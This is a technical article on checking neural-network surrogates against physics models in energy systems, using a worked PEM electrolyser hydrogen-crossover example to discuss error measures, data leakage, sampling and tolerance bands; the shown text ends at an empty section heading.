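# Validating Neural-Network Surrogates Against Physics Models in Safety-Critical Energy Systems

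## What a surrogate is and what it is checked against

A surrogate is a model that engineers fit to the outputs of a slower one so that it gives nearly the same numbers in much less time. In energy engineering, the slower model usually uses physical laws to compute how a machine behaves, such as how hot an electrolyser runs, how quickly a battery ages, or how the pressure in a reactor vessel changes after the cooling water stops. Surrogates today are often neural networks, but the idea is older. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) traces it to the response surfaces of George Box and K. B. Wilson, which are fitted formulas that link the inputs of a process to its outputs. Because a surrogate's answers come from such a fit and not from solving the equations, somebody has to check them before a plant relies on them.

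### Physics models and their cost

A physics model, also called a first-principles model, starts from conservation laws. An example is the cooling model that Zerrougui, Li and Hissel, in *Self-loop physics-informed neural network for model predictive control of PEM electrolyzers*, wrote for a proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolyser, a machine that splits water with electricity across a thin polymer membrane. Their equation for the temperature T of the cell stack is an energy balance:

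C · dT/dt = Q_gen − Q_loss − Q_cool

C is the heat capacity of the stack, Q_gen the heat from electrical losses, Q_loss the heat that escapes to the room and Q_cool the heat that the feed water carries away. Two more balances cover the heat exchanger, and a solver advances all three temperatures in small time steps. Even this physics model is partly empirical, because the cell voltage, which sets Q_gen, comes from a formula with fitted constants.

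Three equations can be solved quickly, but models that resolve space take longer because they divide the machine into small cells and solve for every cell at once. In a typical case, *Digital Twin of an Argon-Hydrogen Plasma Reactor* (2026) reports that one solve with about 410,000 unknowns takes about 20 minutes on a 96-core machine. A trained network could return the fields in milliseconds.

A single twenty-minute run is tolerable, but ten thousand of them in sequence would take 139 days, and safety analysts need runs on that scale. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of risk assessment that follows tens of thousands of possible reactor accidents as they unfold, where running the physics model takes up most of the computing time. Optimisation also needs many runs, because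 a search algorithm evaluates the model again for every candidate it tries.

In control, the model must run fast enough to keep up with the plant. Zerrougui and colleagues used model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to search for the best pump settings over the next ten seconds, applies the first setting, measures again and repeats the search every second. Simulating 1,000 seconds of operation took about 4,443 seconds of processor time with a conventional solver and 874 with a neural network. On that computer, the network was just fast enough to keep up, but the solver would have fallen further behind the plant with every step, even though the model had only three equations.

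### An illustrative electrolyser

The example here is a small physics model, chosen because anyone can compute the right answer by hand. In a PEM electrolyser, hydrogen forms on one side of the membrane and oxygen on the other, and some hydrogen leaks through into the oxygen. *Overview and evaluation of crossover phenomena and mitigation measures* (Fahr, Engel and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower explosion limit as 4 mol% hydrogen in oxygen and the commonly used safety limit as 2 mol%.

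Faraday's law ties gas production to current. Each oxygen molecule takes four electrons, so at current density i the cell makes i/(4F) moles of oxygen per second and square centimetre, where F is the charge of one mole of electrons. Each hydrogen molecule takes two. A leak "equivalent to 0.01 A/cm²" therefore means that hydrogen crosses the membrane at 0.01/(2F). The hydrogen fraction y in the oxygen stream is the leak divided by all the gas there:

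y = [0.01/(2F)] / [0.01/(2F) + i/(4F)]

Multiplying top and bottom by 4F gives

y = 0.02 / (i + 0.02)

At i = 1.0 A/cm² the fraction is 1.96%, at 0.5 it is 3.85%, and at 0.1 it is 16.7%. The stream crosses the 4% limit when the current density falls to 0.48 A/cm². The danger is at low load, where the cell makes less oxygen to dilute a leak that hardly shrinks. This is one reason operators cannot simply turn an electrolyser down when the wind drops. *Fast-Response Balancing Capacity of Alkaline Electrolyzers* (2026) gives a typical minimum of 10 to 50% of full power for large systems.

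The formula holds the leak constant and assumes that none of the leaked hydrogen reacts before it leaves the cell. Real leaks grow somewhat with current, as Fahr and colleagues explain.

### The network that takes the physics model's place

Giacomini and Díez write the task as x(μ) ≈ S(μ): given the inputs μ, find a cheap function S whose output is close to the physics model's output x. A feed-forward network is one choice of S. Numbers pass through it in one direction, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, adds offsets b and bends the result with an activation function φ:

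h = φ(Wx + b)

Without φ, the chain would collapse into a single linear formula. Two activations are common. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feed-forward network built from it computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z), is smooth and levels off at −1 and 1. Zerrougui and colleagues used four hidden layers of 64 tanh units, with roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers in total. The nuclear surrogate of Jeong and colleagues is a transformer, a larger design that weighs earlier time steps against each other and includes ReLU layers.

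Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the reference data, usually a set of physics-model runs. Two ReLU units are enough to show this on the electrolyser. The following function, in per cent, reproduces the physics model exactly at i = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0:

S(i) = 1.96 + 3.77 · ReLU(1 − i) + 28.28 · ReLU(0.5 − i)

Between those three points it draws straight lines, while the true curve sags below them.

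| Current density (A/cm²) | Physics model (%) | Two-unit surrogate (%) | Point used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.67 | 16.67 | fitting |
| 0.2 | 9.09 | 13.46 | testing |
| 0.4 | 4.76 | 7.05 | testing |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 3.85 | fitting |
| 0.6 | 3.23 | 3.47 | testing |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 2.71 | testing |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.96 | fitting |

### Measuring the error

Three measures appear often in this literature. Here, y_k is the physics model's value in test case k, ŷ_k is the surrogate's value, ȳ is the mean of the y_k, and n is the number of cases.

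- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷ_k − y_k|
- Root-mean-square error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷ_k − y_k)²]
- Coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − Σ (y_k − ŷ_k)² / Σ (y_k − ȳ)²

MAE is the average absolute error. RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors weigh more. R² compares the surrogate with a baseline that always predicts the mean, ȳ. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a score below 0 is worse than the baseline. On the four test points in the table, the MAE is 1.8 percentage points, the RMSE is 2.5 points and R² is only 0.07. On the three fitting points, all errors are zero and R² is 1. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were used to calculate it.

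None of the three measures keeps the sign of an error. The two-unit surrogate always overestimates hydrogen, which would shut the electrolyser down early. If every test error had the opposite sign, the MAE, RMSE and R² would be the same, but at 0.4 A/cm² the surrogate would report 2.5% where the physics model gives 4.8%, an explosive mixture. Underestimates also occur outside toy cases. Jeong and colleagues found that one version of their network underestimated, at most time steps, the quantities that rise during an accident.

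Averages over many cases also hide poor results in individual cases. The same group trained networks on simulated 72-hour accidents at a Korean reactor type and tested them on 1,100 accidents held back from training. Their reference network had a median R² of 0.938, but in 3.2% of the accidents R² was below zero. Error also depends on how far ahead the network has to predict. The MAE was 0.0030 of a variable's range when each prediction started from the physics model's own values, but almost nine times as large, 0.0257, when the network had to build on its own earlier predictions, as it must in use.

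Zerrougui and colleagues report RMSEs of 0.025 to 0.041 for their three temperatures without units. If these are in kelvins, the errors are trivial. If they are on the network's internal scale, where 1 stands for 25 K, the largest is about 1 K, or about a fifth of the 5 K temperature difference the controller is meant to maintain.

### Two comparisons

All the errors so far are differences between a surrogate and a physics model. Whether the physics model matches the real plant is a separate matter, and it is easy to lose sight of it behind a good R². For any operating condition,

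|surrogate − plant| ≤ |surrogate − physics model| + |physics model − plant|

More training can shrink the gap between surrogate and physics model. It does nothing for the gap between physics model and plant.

Suppose the membrane in the illustrative electrolyser has thinned, and the true leak is equivalent to 0.02 A/cm² instead of 0.01. The true hydrogen fraction is then 0.04/(i + 0.04), so at i = 0.5 the plant's oxygen contains 7.4% hydrogen. The physics model and a perfect surrogate of it both still use the old leak and give 3.85%. The surrogate has zero error against the physics model, but it puts the stream just below the 4% explosion limit when the real stream is well above it.

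A physics model can be wrong because the measurements used to calibrate it are wrong. Gawas, Kushner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Importance of hydrogen oxidation reaction current in quantifying hydrogen crossover* that at high pressure differences, the oxygen-side catalyst consumes part of the leaked hydrogen, so a leak rate inferred from the outlet gas alone is far too low. A model calibrated on such measurements would understate the leak rate in every reference run.

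The established terms for these checks are verification and validation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as showing that a model solves its equations correctly, and validation as showing that they are the correct equations for the intended use. Validation in this sense needs measurements not used for training or calibration. Testing a surrogate on held-back simulation runs is verification, however many runs there are. The terms are easily confused because machine-learning practitioners call data held back during training a "validation set", and engineers often speak of validating a network "against the physics model" when no measurement is involved.

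Verification requires more than testing on held-back runs. Jakeman and colleagues consider a single test score insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger network, and they ask developers to retrain from different random starting points. The starting point mattered in the nuclear study, where four networks that differed only in the random seed failed, by the R² < 0 criterion, on 35, 53, 30 and 51 of the same 1,100 accidents.

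Comparing a surrogate with its physics model is also easier than comparing it with a real plant. Anyone with computer time can make more physics runs. Plant measurements are scarce, especially where they matter most, because nobody runs an electrolyser at 16.7% hydrogen or melts a reactor core to collect data. This helps explain why published surrogates are usually checked only against the physics model. Jeong and colleagues compared theirs with one accident code, the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP), and with no plant data. Zerrougui and colleagues left experiments to future work.

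### Where the answers go

How much a remaining error matters depends on what happens to the surrogate's output.

In design studies, there is time to check a surrogate's best designs against the physics model. In *Timescale-aware surrogate-assisted multi-objective optimization of battery cell design*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,501 battery cells with physics models, fitted surrogates (decision-tree and kernel methods, not neural networks) and evaluated them at 57,344 points to find out which design parameters mattered. After a further search on the surrogates, they ran the best designs through the physics models again. This catches surrogate errors before anyone builds a cell, but it cannot catch errors in the physics models themselves. Their ageing model leaves out lithium plating, a major cause of wear, and they warn that it does not predict the life of a commercial cell.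 This limits what can be concluded from their most striking result, a 99.31% cut in capacity loss over 200 cycles. The remaining loss is also smaller than any in the training data, and they note that very small losses become sensitive to the solver's numerical tolerances. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) proposes using neural networks in a similar way, to explore reactor designs without repeated simulation.

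When a surrogate is used to advise an operator, a person decides whether to follow its recommendation. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a neural network replaces an underground reservoir simulator in the search for good well settings and is checked against the full simulator. An operator can also check a recommendation against the full simulator if it looks surprising and there is time before the decision.

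In closed-loop control, no person checks the surrogate's predictions before the system acts on them. In the electrolyser study, the network's predictions set two coolant flows every second. Fresh temperature measurements at each step stop errors from accumulating, but a wrong prediction has already moved a valve by the time the next measurement arrives.

Safety analysis does not control equipment directly, but its errors can last longest because its results feed into the design of safety systems and the procedures that crews follow in an emergency. Jeong and colleagues recommend their network only for offline screening of accident scenarios, with doubtful cases sent back to MAAP, and advise against using it for real-time decision support or to establish safety margins.

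## Generating and splitting the reference data

Developers first choose the inputs and their ranges, pick points within those ranges, and run the solver at each point. They then remove failed runs, divide the rest into training and test sets, and train and test the surrogate. A poor choice at any step before training can make the surrogate score better than it should.

### Inputs and ranges

An input that the developer leaves out stays fixed in every run, so the surrogate cannot learn its effect, but adding inputs requires more runs. In *Fast and Generalizable parameter-embedded Neural Operators for Lithium-Ion Battery Simulation*, Panahi, Luder and colleagues (2025) built surrogates of the single-particle model, a simplified battery model that represents each electrode as one spherical particle. They simulated 2,200 runs for a network with a fixed starting charge, 11,000 for one that handled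 any starting charge, and 33,000 for one in which particle size and the speed of lithium diffusion also varied.

The range of each input should end where the physics model stops being reliable. Panahi and colleagues capped the current at 1.5C for this reason (1C is the current that empties a full cell in one hour). Within that limit, sampling somewhat beyond the expected conditions helps because networks interpolate better than they extrapolate. *A machine learning driven 3D+1D model for efficient characterization* (Pan, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) replaced one part of a fuel-cell model with networks that take ten inputs, and deliberately used wider input ranges than the rest of the model would normally require.

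### Sampling designs

A grid contains every combination of a few levels of each input. Ten inputs at five levels each require 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, runs. The physics model that Pan and colleagues replaced takes about 0.8 seconds per run, so running the grid in sequence would take about 90 days. They ran 10,240 points built from the minimum and maximum values, then drew points at random from the whole range, and report 74,200 from this second step.

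Randomly chosen input points form clusters and leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this by dividing each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and using every slice exactly once. For four runs of an electrolyser with two inputs, current and temperature, it takes one current and one temperature from each quarter of their ranges and pairs them at random. This covers each input evenly on its own, but the pairs may line up along a diagonal and leave two corners empty. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points spread over all inputs together. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, chose it for up to 39 inputs. They point out that it does not place extra points where the surrogate performs poorly, because doing so requires an adaptive method.

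Mütter, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for solid oxide fuel cells*, used a simple adaptive rule. For each gas mixture and temperature they computed the cell voltage E at 25 evenly spaced currents, then measured how far each point n lay from a straight line between its neighbours:

dev = |(Eₙ₋₁ + Eₙ₊₁)/2 − Eₙ|

They repeatedly added a point on each side of the largest deviation until the curve had 52 points. Generating all 10,288 curves took about 270 hours on 22 processor cores.

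The same rule works on the illustrative electrolyser. With currents from 0.1 to 1.0 A/cm² in steps of 0.1, the deviation is 2.4 percentage points at 0.2 A/cm² and 0.03 at 0.9 A/cm². The next two runs would therefore be at low load, where the hydrogen content is highest.

The sampling design also determines what an average test error measures. If test currents are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 A/cm², 42% of them lie below 0.48 A/cm², where the oxygen stream is explosive. For a plant that stays out of that range, the average would not represent the surrogate's error in intended operation.

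### Failed runs

Solvers tend to fail where the physics is hardest. In the fuel-cell study, the solver repeatedly failed to converge (its successive approximations did not settle on an answer) at conditions where liquid water begins to appear. A second solver converged for some of these runs but not all. The losses can be much larger. In *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade*, Holt, Zanisi and colleagues (2026) launched 38,412 fusion-plasma simulations and kept the 23,379 that converged. More runs failed as they added more nitrogen.

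Discarding failed runs removes the same conditions from both the training set and the test set. Suppose the electrolyser's solver fails whenever the current is below 0.2 A/cm². An evenly spread sample loses only 11% of its runs, but the highest hydrogen content left in the data drops from 16.7% to 9.1%. A two-unit surrogate fitted to the remaining points at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 A/cm² gives 10.8% hydrogen at 0.1 A/cm², where the physics model gives 16.7%. Testing would not reveal this error because the test set has no runs below 0.2 A/cm².

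Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to document how they treated missing and abnormal runs, since removing these runs can lead to a quite different surrogate than filling them in by interpolation. Readers need the share of runs that failed in each part of the input range, not just the total number of failures, to see whether the data no longer cover a corner of that range.

Some runs finish but give results outside the limits of normal operation. Panahi and colleagues trained on battery runs that crossed the voltage or concentration limits, so that the network had data near those limits, but removed such runs from the test set. Their reported errors therefore cover only valid operation and do not show how well the surrogate predicts a cell crossing its voltage limit, which the designer of a protection system would need to know.

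### Three ways to split

| Held back for testing | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Random points | How well does the surrogate fill gaps between the points it has learned? |
| Whole scenarios or devices | How well does it handle a new run, or a new machine, of a familiar kind? |
| A whole block of conditions | How well does it handle conditions that are absent from the training data? |

The right split depends on how people will use the surrogate. A random split of individual points suits the fuel-cell network, because each row is a separate steady-state calculation and the larger model will evaluate the network at other points in the same ranges. Panahi and colleagues also split their data at random, 90% to 10%, but each of their samples is a complete one-hour simulation, so they tested on whole scenarios held out from training. The nuclear accident study in the previous section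 likewise kept whole accidents for testing.

*Physics-informed neural network surrogate modeling of single particle model for lithium-ion batteries* (2026) gives an example of a held-back block. The training data covers currents up to 10 A. One test used currents between 1.5 and 9 A, and a separate test used 11 and 13 A, both above the training range.

The effect of the choice of split is clearest in studies that try several splits on the same data. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted how many customers on the US East Coast lose power in bad weather in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*. The table gives the mean absolute error, in customers per county per day, for two of their sets of input data.

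| Held back for testing | Standard weather data | Features from a large weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of rows | 1,807 | 1,720 |
| One state at a time | 2,186 | 2,530 |
| One outage event at a time | 2,766 | 3,347 |

The richer features perform better on the random split but worse on a new storm, so a developer who relied on the random split would have picked the wrong model. These measurements are noisy, and a surrogate of a deterministic physics model may lose less accuracy. The averages also weight counties and events differently between splits, which may account for part of the increase in error. The change in ranking is harder to dismiss, because both models are tested on the same cases within each split.

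### Leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during development that it would not have when making a real prediction. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines it roughly this way and ties it to the model's intended use, so a split that is sound for one purpose can leak information for another.

Interpolated data give a simple case. The two-unit surrogate in the previous section fits three physics runs, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 A/cm². Suppose a developer wants more data and fills the gaps between these runs with straight lines, in steps of 0.01. The three runs become 91 rows, and a random split sends 73 to training and 18 to testing. The surrogate draws the same straight lines, so its error on the 18 test rows is zero and its R² is 1. Against fresh physics runs, as already shown, its R² is only 0.07. (A hydrogen-crossover study described later moved from interpolated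 to measured data.)

Neighbouring time steps cause the same problem. Two simulated stacks run at 0.5 A/cm² for an hour while a logger records one row per second. Stack A has a normal membrane and runs at 60 °C. Stack B has the thinned membrane from the previous section and happens to run at 65 °C. The hydrogen content is 3.85% in A and 7.41% in B. The surrogate receives current and temperature but not the condition of the membrane.

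The dataset has 7,200 rows but only two independent cases. A random split leaves 1,440 rows for testing, and a network can score perfectly on them by learning only that 60 °C goes with 3.85% and 65 °C with 7.41%, although temperature has nothing to do with the difference. If the developer holds back stack B instead, the network trains only on rows with 3.85% and will probably predict something close to that, about half the correct value.

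*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) uses the term "adjacency leakage" for near-copies of a test window that end up in the training set. The usual remedy is to keep blocks of time together or to train on the past and test on the future. This was not enough here because each type of attack came from its own recording session, so a detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper limit. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how future values also enter the training windows when a developer cuts a series into overlapping windows before splitting it. The resulting distortion was largest with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

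Developers can also leak information through their own decisions. If they compare many network designs on the test set and report the best, the score is partly luck. Mütter and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop selects the settings and an outer loop measures the result on data the inner loop has not used. They also found that accuracy varied too much between folds, which a single random split would have hidden, so they combined several networks into one. For data like theirs, the split should also keep all 52 points from a curve in the same subset, because they are close neighbours.

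### A battery surrogate tested on whole runs

In *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction*, Lee, Menne and colleagues (2026) built surrogates of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model, a standard physics model of lithium-ion cells. The model computes lithium concentration and electric potential across the thickness of the cell, and lithium concentration within the electrode particles. The surrogates take this whole internal state and the applied current, and predict the state one second later.

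Lee and colleagues generated the data from a planned list of 122 simulated runs, 28 hours in total. The runs covered constant charging and discharging, sine waves, pulses with rests, and three standard driving cycles. Currents ranged from 3C charging to 3.24C discharging, and the starting charge ranged from empty to full. They assigned each whole run to one set, with 83 runs for training, 19 for tuning and 20 for testing, and balanced the sets by charge level and current.

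They compared four network designs of about three million weights each. The best was a U-Net, which processes the state at several spatial resolutions. After 300 steps on its own predictions, its average error across the internal variables was 3% of each variable's range. They also tested five-minute stretches of constant discharge, with these root-mean-square errors:

| Discharge rate | Charge used in 5 minutes (%) | U-Net: charge error (points) | U-Net: voltage error (mV) | Plain feed-forward: charge error (points) | Plain feed-forward: voltage error (mV) |
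|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | 8.3 | 1.20 | 6.9 | 7.94 | 33.5 |
| 2C | 16.7 | 0.73 | 11.7 | 12.40 | 45.6 |
| 3C | 25.0 | 2.23 | 16.1 | 9.20 | 36.0 |

The second column follows from the definition of the C-rate and gives a scale for judging the errors. At 1C, the feed-forward network's error is nearly as large as the whole change in charge it is supposed to track.

Splitting by run removes the leakage between neighbouring seconds, but the training and test runs are still similar in some ways. The ten runs of each driving cycle follow the same current profile from different starting charges, so for any test run, the training set very probably contains a run with the same sequence of currents. Holding back one driving cycle entirely would be a harder test. All runs also share one set of cell properties and a constant temperature, and each prediction starts from the exact internal state, which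 nobody can measure in a real battery. The speed gain was a modest 5.4 times, with the network running on a graphics processor and the solver on a single processor core.

### A fuel-cell model with networks inside

In a fuel cell, gas flows through channels and a porous layer to the thin layers where the reaction takes place. Pan and colleagues modeled the channels and the porous layer in three dimensions. The reaction layers and the membrane are so thin that transport across them dominates, so a one-dimensional electrochemical sub-model can describe them. The three-dimensional computation requires a sub-model run at every mesh point on the boundary in every iteration, so the total computing time is high even though each run takes under a second.

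They therefore trained seven small networks to replace it, each with three hidden layers of 20 units. The ten inputs are the cell voltage, the oxygen content of the air, and the temperature, gas pressure, liquid pressure and humidity on each side. Each network outputs one quantity that crosses the boundary, either the current or the flow of water vapour, liquid water or heat on one side.

#### Networks against the one-dimensional sub-model

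On a random 20% of the simulated points, the root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.04% to 0.17% and the largest single errors from 0.85% to 2.58%. Current had the highest root-mean-square error, at 0.17%. A network with one hidden layer instead of three had an error of 1.6% in current and a worst case of 24%. Pan and colleagues added layers until the error on the test data was acceptable, so the test set was not fully independent. This probably made little difference, because there were many thousands of test points and only a few designs to choose from.

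Each network evaluation took about 0.004 seconds, roughly 0.5% of the 0.7 to 1.2 seconds the sub-model needed. The complete hybrid still took about six minutes for each voltage, because the three-dimensional part takes most of the time. A version with a much cruder formula in place of the sub-model took a similar time, but was slower than the hybrid at 60% and 80% humidity.

The networks also return an answer immediately under conditions where the solver has trouble converging. Some reference runs were missing for those conditions, so the networks' answers there may not be correct.

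#### Hybrid model against a real cell

The other comparison used a 5 cm² fuel cell at 80 °C and an outlet pressure of 250 kPa. Pan and colleagues measured current and electrical resistance over a range of voltages, at inlet humidities of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The hybrid followed the measured curves closely overall but was least accurate in dry conditions. At 40% humidity, it overestimated the resistance at moderate currents and missed a rise in resistance below 0.2 V, so its predicted maximum current was too high.

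Pan and colleagues suspect the membrane properties and simplifications in the one-dimensional sub-model, neither of which more training would fix. The experiment also used only one cell at one temperature and one outlet pressure, whereas the networks' training data span 70 to 90 °C and 2.4 to 3 bar.

### Error in the reference itself

A solver gives approximate answers because it divides space into cells and time into steps, and stops iterating at a set tolerance. Lee and colleagues, for example, divided each of the three regions of their battery into 20 cells. A surrogate trained on such data learns the solution for that mesh, including the errors the mesh introduces.

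The standard check is to refine the mesh and see how much the answer moves. Richardson extrapolation, which Jakeman and colleagues list among the established methods, turns that movement into an error estimate. If halving the cell size h divides the error by 2^p, then

exact value ≈ f(h/2) + [f(h/2) − f(h)] / (2^p − 1)

Suppose an electrolyser code with p = 1 gives 4.05% hydrogen on a coarse mesh and 3.95% on one with cells half the size. The estimated exact solution of the equations is 3.95 − 0.10 = 3.85%, so the finer mesh is still off by about 0.10 points. A surrogate that matches the finer mesh to within 0.02 points is then 0.08 to 0.12 points from that solution, mostly because of the mesh error.

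Two physics codes can differ by much more, because they may solve different equations. Pan and colleagues cite a simplified fuel-cell model whose predictions differ by over 15% from those of the full three-dimensional version. This is far above the 0.17% error of their own networks, although the two percentages may be relative to different quantities. Mütter and colleagues collected published voltage errors of solid oxide fuel-cell models against experiments and found errors of 1.5 to 4% for two-dimensional models, so two such models could differ by 8% if each had a 4% error in opposite directions.

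Agreement at one operating point does not prevent this. Suppose a second code for the illustrative electrolyser uses a leak that grows with current, 0.008 + 0.004 · i A/cm². At 0.5 A/cm², both codes use a leak of 0.010 A/cm² and give 3.85% hydrogen, so a measurement there could not distinguish them. At 0.1 A/cm², the original code gives 16.7% and the second gives 14.4%. At full load, 1.0 A/cm², they give 1.96% and 2.34%, on opposite sides of the 2% safety limit.

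## How tolerance bands are set and tested

A tolerance band is the largest difference between surrogate and reference that engineers accept for a stated use, and its width depends on the decision at stake. At 0.1 A/cm², the two electrolyser codes described above differ by 2.3 percentage points of hydrogen, but this affects no decision because both predict hydrogen levels in the oxygen stream far above the 4% explosion limit. At 1.0 A/cm² they differ by only 0.4 points, but their predictions fall on opposite sides of the 2% safety limit, so the choice of code determines whether an operator who follows that limit stops the plant.

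Jakeman and colleagues call the acceptance criterion subjective and say that developers have to agree on it with the people who will rely on the predictions. They suggest that a forecast of sea-level change by 2100 might need a precision of 1% of the mean, and that aerospace design might need much higher precision.

Energy plants usually have a limit to stay below, which makes the choice of tolerance band less arbitrary. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main electricity grids, works under a rule requiring models of power plants to be accurate enough to set the grid's operating limits "with the lowest practical safety margins" (quoted in the final report on AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines*, 2018). An operator can still use a less accurate model, but has to stay further from the limit and so gives up capacity.

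### Dividing the margin

Suppose measurements show that the illustrative physics model is within 0.6 points of the plant, and tests show that the surrogate is within 0.3 points of the physics model. In the worst case the two errors add, and the oxygen contains 0.9 points more hydrogen than the surrogate predicts. To keep the hydrogen at or below 4.0%, the operator can run the plant only where the surrogate predicts at most 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1%.

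Engineers often combine errors as a root-sum-square instead, which gives √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67 points and allows operation up to a predicted 3.33%. The last column shows the effect on the plant, calculated with the hydrogen formula.

| How the errors combine | Allowance (points) | Highest permitted prediction (%) | Lowest current density (A/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
| Root-sum-square | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
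| Simple sum | 0.90 | 3.10 | 0.63 |

The root-sum-square comes from the variance of a sum. If e_p is the physics model's error and e_s the surrogate's, then

Var(e_p + e_s) = Var(e_p) + Var(e_s) + 2 Cov(e_p, e_s)

The last term is zero if the errors are independent. The calculation also assumes that both errors average zero and that 0.6 and 0.3 are the same multiple of their respective standard deviations, for example two. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the allowance grows to 0.79 points and the permitted prediction falls to 3.21%. If the correlation is 1, the allowance is the simple sum of 0.6 and 0.3.

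Independence is easier to assume than to demonstrate. A root-sum-square suits errors that vary from case to case and partly cancel, but a fixed bias does not cancel. For instance, a thinned membrane makes the physics model underestimate hydrogen content in every hour of operation until someone replaces the membrane. If this shortfall is a constant 0.6 percentage points and the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the true hydrogen content would exceed 4% in about 32% of operating conditions at a predicted 3.33%, and in about 2% at a predicted 3.1%.

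Halving the surrogate's error to 0.15 points raises the permitted prediction from 3.1% to 3.25% under the simple sum, and from 3.33% to 3.38% under the root-sum-square. Halving the physics model's error instead raises it to 3.4% and 3.58%, respectively. In this example, better plant measurements would therefore raise the permitted prediction more than further training of the surrogate would.

An allowance that leaves out a source of error will be too small. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of uncertainty in a simulation: its parameters, the measurements, the numerical solution, missing physics and, where there is one, the surrogate. It reports that most nuclear studies that used machine-learned surrogates to estimate a physics model's uncertainty left out the surrogate's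 own error. In the electrolyser, that omission would raise the permitted prediction from 3.1 to 3.4%.

The same error can also be counted twice. An operator who works to the 2% limit is already 2 points below the explosion limit. If that gap is meant to cover model error, subtracting another 0.9 points counts the error again and would rule out operation at every load up to 1.0 A/cm², where the model gives 1.96%. If the gap is meant to cover other problems, such as faulty sensors and slow valves, the 0.9 points must still be subtracted.

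### Kinds of band

An absolute band has a fixed width, while a relative band widens as the quantity increases. For the electrolyser, a ±10% band is the same width as a ±0.3 percentage point band at 3% hydrogen, narrower below that level and wider above it.

| Current density (A/cm²) | Physics model (%) | Accepted under ±0.3 points (%) | Accepted under ±10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.67 | 16.37–16.97 | 15.00–18.33 |
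| 0.5 | 3.85 | 3.55–4.15 | 3.46–4.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.66–2.26 | 1.76–2.16 |

The absolute band is needlessly strict at 0.1 A/cm², where the plant should not be running. The relative band is stricter at full load, which helps an operator who works to the 2% limit. Relative bands work poorly when the quantity can approach zero, because the accepted error then approaches zero too.

A one-sided band limits errors only in the dangerous direction, which for hydrogen is underestimation. The two-unit surrogate from the first section never underestimates between 0.1 and 1.0 A/cm², so it passes any one-sided band there, although it is 4.4 points too high at 0.2 A/cm². The operator then needs an allowance only for the physics model and can run the plant until the surrogate predicts 3.4%. The surrogate reaches 3.4% at 0.62 A/cm² and the physics model at 0.57, so the surrogate's overestimates reduce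 the plant's flexibility somewhat but do not make it less safe.

Standard training uses squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so it does not favour errors on the safe side. Jakeman and colleagues suggest an asymmetric loss, such as the quantile loss, for models that have to capture large events. If u is the true value minus the prediction, the quantile loss is τu for underestimates and (1 − τ)|u| for overestimates. At τ = 0.95, it penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size.

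Bands also differ in whether they apply to each case or to an average. A surrogate that is exact in nine cases out of ten and 2 points too low in the tenth has a mean absolute error of 0.2 points, so it passes a 0.3-point band on the average but fails the same band applied to each case. An average of signed errors is a weaker test still, because a 2-point overestimate in another case would bring it to zero. Average bands suit uses that add up many predictions, such as a yearly energy yield, but an explosion limit needs a band on each case because a single case can cross the limit.

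### Why R² is not a tolerance

Published surrogates often come with a value of R² and no tolerance. Rearranging the definition of R² shows what it implies for the error:

RMSE = s · √(1 − R²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reference values in the test set. If s is 2.5 points, an R² of 0.99 means a root-mean-square error of 0.25 points. This is below the 0.3 points in the electrolyser's allowance, but 0.3 was meant as a limit on individual errors. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, about 23% of them exceed 0.3 points in size, and half of those are underestimates. In a test of 100 cases, the same R² could also result from 99 exact predictions and one error of 2.5 points.

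R² depends on the test range too. With currents spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 A/cm², the hydrogen content has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and a root-mean-square error of 0.25 points gives an R² of 0.994. From 0.5 to 1.0 A/cm², the standard deviation is only 0.53 points, and the same error gives an R² of 0.78. A developer can therefore raise R² by adding test cases at loads where the plant will never run.

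### The 95/95 criterion

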